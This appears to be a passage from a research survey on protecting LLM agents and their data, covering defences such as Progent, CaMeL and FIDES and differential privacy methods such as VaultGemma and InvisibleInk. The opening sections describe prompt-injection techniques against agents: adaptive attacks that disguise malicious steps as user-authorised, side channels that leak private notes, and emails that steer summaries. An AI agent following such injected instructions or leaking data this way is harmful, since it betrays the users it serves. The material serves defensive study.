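In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an adaptive attack, a kind that had defeated many filters. They used the small model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. The attack presented the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

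| AgentDojo tasks | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. If so, the 2.6% is due at least as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

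The test supports few other conclusions. It used eight user tasks from each of three areas, and in one area no attack succeeded even without a defence. The three repeat runs gave similar results, but they used the same tasks and the same hand-written attack. Nobody tried an automated search for better wording, or an attack that used only the tools Progent already allowed. A stronger agent might also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. Shi and colleagues found similar success rates, of about 0.5% to 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks on Progent with GPT-4o.

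Here the defence also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model. The small model may have written poor rules, since Shi and colleagues saw little loss with GPT-4o.

### What still gets through

Information-flow control depends on somebody labelling the data correctly. If the clinician pastes a stranger's text into her request, the software will treat it as hers. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Dongol notes that a calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations to it. CaMeL also assumes that each tool works as described, according to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), but an attacker may have written the description. Progent relies on correct rules instead of labels, and *Extending the Formalism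 and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

Side channels can leak data even when every label is right. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two, one using error messages. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent with CaMeL-style labels sends an outsider either "1" or "0", depending on the isolated model's answer to a question. Both messages are harmless constants, so they pass the check, but an attacker who controls the answer can make it depend on the user's private notes. Dongol has not yet analysed CaMeL's stricter mode, which is intended to close this channel.

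None of these systems prevents harm done through permitted actions. The attacker's email could make the assistant leave an abnormal blood result out of the summary, and the assistant would send that summary to Dr Osei without failing any check. A poisoned passage in the guideline library can mislead a reader in the same way. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that steer the agent's choice among permitted options, such as persuading it to buy the attacker's product instead of a competitor's.

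Many agents have no fixed plan and choose each step after reading the result of the last one. Dongol's method doesn't apply to them because there is no reference agent to compare them with. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but about 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, require actions that depend on what the agent reads. Systems often ask the user to approve the action in such cases. But people who get many requests tend to stop reading them, and an attacker can write an email that makes a bad request look reasonable. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area.

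The loss of usefulness may shrink. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code, and FIDES's improvement with o1 supports this. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a loss of at most three percentage points on eight benchmarks. Their monitor traces where each tool call's inputs came from and checks the call's effects against the user's request. But they proved their guarantee for a strict version of the monitor and tested a looser one, which can let a call through after one of its checks has blocked it. An adaptive search against the looser version failed on all 30 targets, but even if those were independent random trials, the true success rate could be nearly 10%.

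There is little sign so far that vendors use these designs in products. Narisetty and colleagues mention a "deployed form" of FIDES but don't name a product. Microsoft's researchers have published a tutorial and code for FIDES. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, and the attack success rate fell to around 1%. Those were the researchers' own experiments, so they don't show that either toolkit's vendor has adopted Progent.

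## Differential privacy during training

Limits on tools control where an agent sends data, but they do nothing about text that the model has memorised. Developers can limit that risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. A proof then bounds how much an attacker can learn about each item of training data, whatever method they use.

### The definition

Let $D$ be a training set and $D'$ the same set without one of its items. A training procedure $M$ involves chance, so it could produce many different models from the same data. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible models,

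$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped.

For example, $S$ could be all the models that give the right diagnosis when asked about a certain patient. Suppose training without the patient's note produces such a model 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 2$, training with the note can produce one at most about 7.4% of the time, because $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The other number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for rare results that break this limit.

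The definition also limits what an attacker can infer. Suppose an attacker knows every other item in the training set and wants to know whether it also contains a particular note. If $\delta = 0$, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 2$, even odds become at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of about 88%.

| Epsilon | Odds grow by at most | An attacker who starts at 50% can reach | An attacker who starts at 1% can reach |
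|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | over 99.9999% | 99.99% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may succeed much less often. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* that $\varepsilon = 1000$ gives no meaningful formal protection against this kind of guess. They also cite experiments in which even larger values protected against attempts to reconstruct training examples, though this protection is empirical rather than proven.

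### One step of private training

The standard method is a modified form of ordinary training, called differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each step goes as follows:

1. The software picks a batch of training examples at random.
2. For each example it computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to adjust the weights to predict that example better.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient $g_i$ is longer than a fixed limit $c$, the software shrinks it to length $c$.
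4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size $B$.
5. It updates the weights using the result.

The noisy average is

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\left\{1, \frac{c}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right\} + \sigma c\, z\right),$$

where $z$ is a list of independent draws from a standard bell curve and $\sigma$, the noise multiplier, sets the amount of noise. Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the total by at most $c$, however unusual the example is. The noise can then hide a change of that size.

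A separate program, called a privacy accountant, adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. The total grows more slowly than the number of steps, and random sampling reduces it further, because the attacker doesn't know which batches included a given example. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, give a rule for a common range of settings. For $K$ steps on $n$ examples, the noise in the averaged gradient has to be at least proportional to

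$$\frac{\sqrt{K \log(1/\delta)}}{n\,\varepsilon}.$$

Four times as many steps therefore require twice as much noise, and twice as many examples require half as much.

The update in step 5 can't weaken the guarantee, because it uses only gradients that are already noisy. Developers can therefore use any update rule. But the proof assumes that they set the batch size, the noise and other settings without looking at the private data. If a hospital tried twenty settings on its patients' notes and kept the best, the accountant's total for the final run would leave out the privacy loss from the other nineteen runs.

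### Large batches and small models

The noise must be large enough to mask any one example's clipped gradient, so a somewhat larger batch needs about the same amount of noise. Because the noisy sum of gradients is divided by the batch size $B$, a larger batch makes the noise smaller relative to the average gradient.

VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion weights that Google released in September 2025, shows how much batch size matters. Its developers used a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 examples. With these settings, the noise in the averaged gradient typically has a length of about $0.04c$, while the gradient can have a length of up to $c$. With the same noise multiplier and a batch of 1,024, the noise would have a length of about $19c$, far longer than the gradient.

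Larger batches also use each example more often, which adds to the privacy loss. For $n$ examples and $K$ steps, McKenna and colleagues estimate that returns diminish beyond a batch size of roughly $n\sqrt{\varepsilon/K}$. For VaultGemma this would be tens of millions of examples, so computing power probably limited its batch size. Gaponov and colleagues found that the best batch size was 10 to 100 times larger with privacy than without, for an image classifier and a language model with 30 million parameters.

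Private training requires more computing resources than ordinary training, partly because it uses big batches. It also has to compute each example's gradient separately before clipping it, which takes more memory and computation than computing the batch's total gradient directly, as ordinary training software can.

McKenna and colleagues worked out how best to use a fixed amount of computation. They trained versions of BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, and without noise for comparison. To avoid training with very large batches, they used batches of 1,024 and assumed the result depends on batch size mainly through $\sigma/B$, the ratio of noise to batch size. They then fitted curves that predict a model's error from its size, the number of training steps and this ratio.

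The best private models were much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Ordinary training works well with about 20 tokens per parameter, but private training with $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000. Training with settings chosen this way took 5 to 100 times less computation than training with more conventional ones.

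More computation also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and $\varepsilon = 1$, models improved little beyond about $10^{20}$ operations, when the best model had 114 million parameters. To improve the model further, the developer would need data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. Hospitals are likely to reach this limit early, because few have records from close to 100 million patients.

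### VaultGemma

Google used a revised version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, and the predicted final training error was within 1% of the actual value. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes training the model from the start with $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations by the usual approximation.

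Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens it had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, or roughly four passes through the data. That is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, well within the range McKenna and colleagues recommend.

The next table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The tests cover school science (ARC-E), choosing a plausible ending to a passage (HellaSwag), reasoning about social situations (SIQA) and trivia.

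| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | SIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8% | 39.1% | 46.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 71.3% | 61.0% | 49.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 51.1% | 47.9% | not given | 6.0% |

The VaultGemma Team says its model is comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. This is fair on average, although GPT-2 is clearly better on HellaSwag and VaultGemma answers nearly twice as many trivia questions correctly. Differential privacy probably doesn't account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the older data and design of Gemma 2.

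The team also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. The model produced no exact or near-exact matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model produced some.

No language model larger than VaultGemma seems to have appeared since that was pre-trained entirely with differential privacy. In June, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still presented VaultGemma as proof that the method works at production scale. *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention*, Google Research's list of its posts on these subjects, shows no successor up to October 2026.

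### What counts as one item

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to individual sequences, which don't correspond one-to-one with documents or people. Before training, the software packed short documents together and split long ones. A 5,000-token document fills at least five sequences, so it has a weaker guarantee than a document that fits in one.

Repetition weakens the guarantee too. The developers sampled documents from better sources more often, and a single document could appear up to seven times, although for most sources the figure was below three. The proof treats each copy as a separate item. To hide all the copies of a document, the bound has to cover several changes to the dataset at once. Gaponov and colleagues give the rule for two changes, under which $\varepsilon$ doubles and $\delta$ grows by a factor of $1 + e^{\varepsilon}$. Extending the same argument to seven copies gives

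$$\varepsilon = 7 \times 2 = 14, \qquad \delta = (1 + e^{2} + e^{4} + \dots + e^{12}) \times 1.1 \times 10^{-10} \approx 2 \times 10^{-5}.$$

This bound would then allow an attacker who started at even odds to become almost certain that the document was in the training data. A more careful calculation might give a smaller number, but the published guarantee doesn't include one.

The guarantee doesn't hide a fact that many different documents mention. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, explain that the model responds essentially as if it had not been trained on a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many. A differentially private model can therefore learn that Paris is the capital of France, but it could also learn a politician's illness from a hundred news reports, or a private person's address from a hundred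 copied web pages.

Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting each user's data as a whole where developers know which data belongs to whom. A hospital knows which notes belong to each patient, so it could protect patients instead of notes. For the patient with forty notes, note-level protection at $\varepsilon = 2$ gives a simple bound of 80, which is no protection in practice. Patient-level protection requires more noise, however, because the number of examples $n$ in the noise formula becomes the number of patients. If the hospital has 2 million notes from 100,000 patients, it needs about 20 times as much noise for the same $\varepsilon$ and number of steps.

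### Privacy and false statements

A model that can't retain rare facts might omit them or invent something in their place. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that differentially private models often invent facts.

They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science, all written after GPT-J's original training data ended. They then gave the model each title and had it write the article. Another model split the result into separate claims and checked each against the real article. They did the same with VaultGemma and several ordinary models, without fine-tuning. The table shows the average share of claims that the checking model judged correct.

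| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-J, private fine-tuning, epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-J, private fine-tuning, epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 49.4% | 50.3% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 27.7% | 39.1% |

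Ordinary fine-tuning raised GPT-J's score on the AI articles by 4.8 points, but private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 16$ raised it by only 0.9. The private models did about as well as the original model, which had never seen the articles. In fine-tuning, then, private models make more false statements than ordinarily fine-tuned ones mostly because they improve less on the articles. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably harm what GPT-J already knew.

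Five graduate students checked claims from 30 of the AI topics without relying on the automatic scores. In the better articles, they judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims true and 43% of the private model's. The real article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but 32% of the private model's.

The effect was larger for private pre-training. VaultGemma scored about 11 points below Gemma 3 on the science articles and no better than GPT-2, which predates those articles. Gemma 2 was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma and also scored about 11 points higher, although it has twice as many parameters.

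According to Ramesh and colleagues, the errors occur because private training spreads the model's probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. A developer could easily miss this because the private models often did better on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text.

Another experiment trained the small version of GPT-2 on made-up facts, such as the capitals of invented countries, over 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At $\varepsilon = 30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass to be learned, and at $\varepsilon = 13$ or less the model learned none. These thresholds probably don't apply to large training runs, because the made-up facts came to only 580 sentences per pass and private training needs far more data than that. VaultGemma, for example, learned some trivia at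 $\varepsilon = 2$.

The hospital could respond by using private fine-tuning only to teach its assistant the format and vocabulary of clinical notes, and supplying the facts through retrieval. The patient data would then be in the prompt, where the training guarantee doesn't apply.

### Private fine-tuning

Developers usually train large models privately only during fine-tuning, because private pre-training is expensive and produces a weaker model. They take an ordinary pre-trained model and fine-tune it on sensitive data, clipping gradients and adding noise. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, applies this method to a code-completion model.

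When a model is fine-tuned with differential privacy, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The VaultGemma Team argues that the original model may already have memorised personal information from the web, which private fine-tuning doesn't erase. Anyone who can download the weights can search for that information for as long as they like. Calling such a model "private" could therefore give users a false sense of security.

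Supporters of private fine-tuning can reply that it was never meant to protect the web data. Sinha defines the aim as protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset from extraction. This fits the hospital's needs, since its clinical notes shouldn't be on the web, and any web data the original model memorised is exposed whether or not the hospital fine-tunes that model. The reply is sound as long as the hospital says which data the guarantee covers. Private fine-tuning doesn't help a patient whose records leaked online before pre-training. The hospital could cover both stages by privately fine-tuning VaultGemma, but it would start from a much less capable model.

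The original training data may also affect how much the fine-tuned model leaks. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with a billion parameters, on text either similar to its original training data or different from it. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with membership inference, which tries to work out whether a given text was in the training data. They scored each attack by how often it ranked a text from the fine-tuning data above one from outside it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

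At $\varepsilon = 8$, the strongest attack averaged 0.78 on text similar to the pre-training data and 0.73 on different text. A simpler attack scored 0.55 and 0.51. Data that resembles the pre-training data therefore seems to leak more at the same $\varepsilon$, even when none of it overlaps. However, when only the model's last layer was fine-tuned, the strongest attack did better on the different text.

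The strongest attack's scores may overstate the leakage. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, differential privacy limits such a score to about 0.55 if the two groups of texts are otherwise alike, but the attack averaged 0.64 on similar text and reached 0.80 in some tests. Unless the private training was faulty, some of the signal must have come from elsewhere, such as differences between the two groups or the second model that the attack uses for comparison. The simpler attack scored about 0.51 at this setting, within the limit.

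### Keyboard models

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, uses small language models to correct typing and suggest the next word. Google trains them on what people type, using federated learning. In the original version of this method, each phone computed gradients from its own text and sent them to a server. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates the first formal privacy guarantees for these models to 2022. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues improved the results by pre-training the models before private training.

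Here the guarantee covers everything that one device contributes, which comes much closer to protecting a person than VaultGemma's sequence-level guarantee does. It therefore depends on how many times each device takes part in training. This was hard to control in the original system because phones could take part only while charging and connected to WiFi.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a new system in which phones upload encrypted text and Google's servers train on it inside trusted execution environments. Outsiders can inspect the training program to check that it adds the required noise. Since the uploads arrive before training starts, the software can spread each device's participation evenly across rounds. In an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, no device took part more than 3 times, compared with up to 8 in the old system.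 For the same privacy guarantee, the noise multiplier fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

Google tested the new English model against the old one on groups of 3.5 million devices each. People typed equally fast with both and corrected the suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

Daly and colleagues report that the new model used a third of the privacy budget, 0.215 instead of 0.641. These figures use a different scale, zero-concentrated differential privacy. The standard conversion with $\delta = 10^{-10}$ gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7 instead of 8.3, so the improvement looks smaller on the more familiar scale. The largest models Google has trained with the new system have 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors and faster communication between the servers.

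## Differential privacy when the model answers

Private training does not protect records that a developer later puts in the prompt. Suppose the hospital wants realistic discharge notes to give to a software supplier. It could show the model a real note and ask for a similar one, but Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) warn in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* that the result could keep the meaning of the original. In their survey *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) call it a common and dangerous misconception that synthetic data is inherently private.

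Private prediction is a safer method in which the model draws on many notes at once and the software limits how much each note can affect the text. The guarantee's $\varepsilon$ then bounds what the finished text reveals about any single note.

### Choosing a token from many prompts

Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, work with the scores behind a model's next-token probabilities, where a higher score means a more likely token. Their method has five steps:

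1. The software puts each note in its own prompt with the same instruction, and prepares one more prompt with no note.
2. It runs the model on every prompt to get the next-token scores.
3. For each note, it subtracts the no-note scores, which leaves the difference that the note makes. It clips each difference to between $-C$ and $C$.
4. It averages the clipped differences over the $B$ notes and adds them to the no-note scores.
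5. It picks a token at random using the resulting probabilities, adds the token to every prompt and charges the privacy budget.

If one of 15 notes mentions a rare drug, the drug's score might rise by 8 in that note's prompt. With $C = 1$, clipping reduces the rise to 1 and averaging reduces it to 1/15, so the drug becomes only about 7% more likely. If ten of the notes mention warfarin, an otherwise unlikely word, its probability nearly doubles, so the text reflects what the notes have in common.

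The method needs no added noise, because the random choice of token already hides small changes. Blanking out one note can change any token's probability by a factor of at most $e^{2C/(B\tau)}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. With $B = 15$ notes, $C = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the maximum factor is 1.14.

Every token uses up some of the budget, however. Vinod and colleagues prove that a text of $T$ tokens costs

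$$\rho = \frac{T C^2}{2 B^2 \tau^2}$$

on the zero-concentrated scale that Google also uses for its keyboard models. A budget of $\varepsilon = 10$ with $\delta = 10^{-6}$ converts to a $\rho$ of about 1.35. At $\tau = 1$, the formula then allows texts of these lengths:

| Notes per text | Longest text if $C = 1$ | Longest text if $C = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 132 tokens | 2 tokens |
| 15 | 608 | 9 |
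| 31 | 2,600 | 40 |
| 127 | about 43,600 | 681 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, 15 notes with $C = 1$ would pay for only seven tokens.

The last column shows why private prediction used to be so inefficient. Amin and colleagues clipped the whole score, including the part that reflects grammar, and Vinod and colleagues estimate that this needs a $C$ of about 8. The notes change the score by much less, so a $C$ of about 1 leaves most of their effect intact.

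Using more notes per text also means producing fewer texts, because each note contributes to only one. Reusing a note would use up more of the privacy budget. With 15 notes per text, the synthetic collection can be at most a fifteenth the size of the original.

### What the budget bought

In practice, InvisibleInk fixes the budget and the maximum length, then makes $C$ small enough to stay within that budget. The text doesn't break off early, but on a tight budget it becomes roughly what the model would have written without any notes.

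Vinod and colleagues used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to write 1,000 hospital discharge summaries, with notes from MIMIC, a research collection of de-identified records, as the private data. They measured quality with MAUVE, a score for how closely a set of texts resembles the real ones. The model scored 68.6% without the notes. At $\varepsilon = 10$ it scored 72.0% with 7 notes per summary and 75.0% with 31. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the scores were 66.9% and 69.2%, so the notes made no clear difference.

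The method of Amin and colleagues needed 127 notes per text to reach 70.1% at $\varepsilon = 10$, and produced nothing with 31 or fewer. The software runs the model once per note for every token, so InvisibleInk needs far fewer runs because it uses fewer notes. With 7 notes, it still takes eight runs per token, and it needs the model's scores, which many providers of rented models don't supply.

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *SYNBENCH*, had even less success with the older method when they tried to produce a synthetic version of PsyTAR, a set of about 5,000 social media posts on drug side effects. The method saves privacy budget by using the no-note model's token when the private prompts would give a similar result. Vinod and colleagues found that it had to use the private prompts about 25% of the time, but on PsyTAR it had to use them about 90% of the time. The budget ran out before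 the model had written enough text to represent the dataset. Larger batches would have helped, but the dataset was too small to supply them. Sun and colleagues did not test InvisibleInk.

### Private evolution and private fine-tuning

Private evolution needs only a model's text output. The model first writes a batch of texts without seeing any private data. Each private record then votes for the text most similar to it, and the software adds noise to the vote counts. The model rewrites the texts with the most votes to produce new candidates, and the process repeats. Each round of voting uses some of the privacy budget, but generating tokens does not, so long texts use no more of it than short ones. A hospital could use this method with a rented model because its patient notes never enter a prompt.

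A developer can also fine-tune a model on the notes with differential privacy and have it write new ones. The training uses the privacy budget, and the model can then produce any amount of text without further privacy loss. Ponomareva and colleagues judge that this method gives the best text when there is enough data and computing power.

Sun and colleagues compared both approaches on nine health, financial and legal datasets, with $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 4. They also tested private steering, which measures once, with noise, how the private texts shift the model's internal numbers and then applies that shift as the model writes. To judge the results, they trained classifiers on the synthetic text and tested them on real text. These are scores out of 100 at $\varepsilon = 4$, using a Llama model with a billion parameters:

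| Dataset | Trained on real text | Always guessing the commonest label | Private fine-tuning | Private evolution | Private steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on drug side effects (PsyTAR) | 79.5 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 58.0 | 47.8 |
| Discharge summaries (MIMIC) | 76.3 | 52.5 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 59.4 |
| Cancer research sentences | 71.7 | 9.1 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 22.9 |
| Financial news | 79.6 | 41.1 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 70.4 |

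No method was best in every test, and on a set of refugee cases none did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. The datasets held between 620 and about 10,300 records, which may be too few to show the strengths of private fine-tuning. A hospital department with a few thousand notes would face the same difficulty.

Even these scores may overstate how well the methods work, because the models had probably read some of the "private" text before. Sun and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of PsyTAR appears in public web data. In a controlled test, when they increased the share of the cancer sentences that the model had already seen from none to all, the classifiers recovered up to 3.4 percentage points more of the benefit of training on real data.

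They also ran a membership inference attack on the synthetic text. At some settings the attack did better than the guarantee allows, and they suggest the model's earlier exposure to the data as one reason. But that exposure is the same whether or not a record is in the private set, so it can't explain the result by itself. Chance is a more likely explanation, because they ran only 100 trials.

### A synthetic library for retrieval

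The budget problem is worse for a retrieval service because every answer uses more of the budget. If each answer has $\varepsilon = 10$, a thousand answers add up to about 10,000, which provides no meaningful guarantee. Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* by making a private synthetic copy of the library once and answering every question from it.

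A copy that reflects only what all the records share would lose the facts people ask about, so the software writes one text for each group of documents. It counts keywords across the documents, adds noise to the counts and groups the documents by the most common keywords. It then removes documents that don't fit their group and uses private prediction to write each text.

Mori and colleagues tested the method on invented medical records covering 100 fictitious diseases, so that the library was the only source of information about them. The table shows how often two models named the right disease across 1,000 questions.

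| Source of the answers | Total epsilon | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records, unprotected | no limit | 87.0% | 86.2% |
| Real records, private prediction for each answer | about 10,000 | 59.9% | 48.9% |
| Synthetic library, private evolution or the method of Amin and colleagues | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Synthetic library, grouped by keyword | 10 | 67.3% | 61.3% |

With unprotected records, Llama revealed patients' full names 22 times in 1,000 ordinary questions and 81 times in 100 questions designed to extract them. With the grouped synthetic library, it did so an average of 2.4 times and 1 time, respectively.

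The guarantee is looser than it looks, because Mori and colleagues set $\delta$ at $10^{-3}$. By their formula, $\varepsilon$ would be about 13 at the $\delta$ of $10^{-6}$ that Vinod and colleagues use. The guarantee also covers only one version of the library. If the hospital adds records and rebuilds the copy, it uses more of the privacy budget for every old record it reuses.

The method is less accurate for rare diseases. Phi-4-mini named the right disease 79% of the time when more than 150 documents mentioned it, but less than 1% of the time when 30 or fewer did. Mori and colleagues argue that any private system must have this weakness, since a reliable answer about a very rare disease would reveal that someone in the records has it. The method could help a clinician who asks which side effects the hospital's patients commonly report, but not a clinician with an unusual case.

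### How Google studies the use of its AI products

Statistics about large numbers of people suit differential privacy much better, and Google has applied it to real users' data in two systems.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system that studies how people use Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones. If a user has agreed to share data, the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them to sealed hardware, which is meant to stop even Google from reading them. There, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model sorts each transcript into a topic such as "reminder" or "business meeting". The software counts the transcripts in each topic, adds noise to the counts and withholds any topic that too few transcripts share. Only the remaining counts leave the hardware, with a differential privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$.

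The guarantee holds however the model behaves. Even if a developer asked the model a question designed to single out one person, that person's transcript could change the counts only slightly, and the noise would hide the change.

Lagzdin and Ramage call the guarantee "user-level", but the system's technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), gives the current privacy unit as a single upload from a device. The two descriptions match only if each user uploads once in the period covered. If a user uploads five times, the simple bound rises to $\varepsilon = 5$. Cheu and colleagues plan to support units that cover a user's uploads over a chosen period. They also acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels such as timing.

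The other system, Urania, summarises chatbot conversations. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, designed it as an alternative to Anthropic's Clio, which asks a language model to leave personal details out of its summaries. Clio's protection therefore depends on how well the model follows that instruction. Urania works in these steps:

1. It groups conversations with similar embeddings, using a differentially private clustering method.
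2. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small.
3. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. The software counts them and adds noise.
4. A model writes a summary of each group from its top keywords alone, without seeing the conversations.

The privacy unit is one conversation, and the total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the amounts used for clustering, group sizes and keyword counts. Building the keyword list from private conversations adds to this total.

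Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, report that language models acting as judges preferred Urania's summaries to those of a simplified imitation of Clio up to 70% of the time. A membership inference attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the imitation, where random guessing would score 0.5. The difference is small, and the proof is a better reason to trust Urania than this test.

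Urania began as a research project, but Google has since used it on real conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 about making or editing images. The total $\varepsilon$ for all their aggregate statistics was at most 0.04, so publishing them could shift an attacker's odds about one conversation by at most about 4%. For someone with 100 conversations in the sample, a simple bound on $\varepsilon$ is $100 \times 0.04 = 4$.

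| System | Privacy unit | Epsilon | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private counts in sealed hardware | one upload | 1 | in production for Recorder |
| Urania | one conversation | at most 0.04 for the Gemini statistics | a published study of Gemini users |

The systems also protect data from different people. Urania limits what readers of the results can learn, but Google's servers still process the conversations. The Recorder system is designed to keep the transcripts from Google as well, though on a smaller scale. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* gives the Recorder system's batch size as up to roughly 100,000 inputs and lists private clustering and synthetic data as future work.

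### Questions about one patient

None of these methods suits the hospital assistant's most ordinary task. When a clinician asks for a patient's latest potassium result, the answer has to depend on that patient's record, and differential privacy limits how much it can.

Suppose the assistant gives the right result 99% of the time with the record in the prompt and 1% of the time without it. Ignoring $\delta$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ must then be at least 99, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 4.6 for a single answer. A hundred such answers about the same patient would bring the total $\varepsilon$ to 460. A much smaller $\varepsilon$ would make the assistant useless to the clinician. A larger one would also let a stranger learn the result by asking the same question, because the bound is the same for every reader.

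The hospital therefore needs access rules. Before retrieving anything, the software has to check who is asking and which records that person may see. An authorised clinician then gets the exact result, and the record never enters the prompt for anyone else.

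## Tests for memorised training data and attempts to delete it

Access rules keep a patient's record out of other people's prompts, but they don't protect a note that was used to train the model. If the hospital fine-tuned its model without differential privacy, no theorem limits what the model retained, so the hospital can only test for leaks. If it finds one, or a patient asks it to erase a note, it has to try to remove the note's influence from the trained model.

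### The 50-token test

In the standard test, which VaultGemma passed, the tester gives the model 50 tokens of training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's minimum length for a match that coincidence can't reasonably explain.

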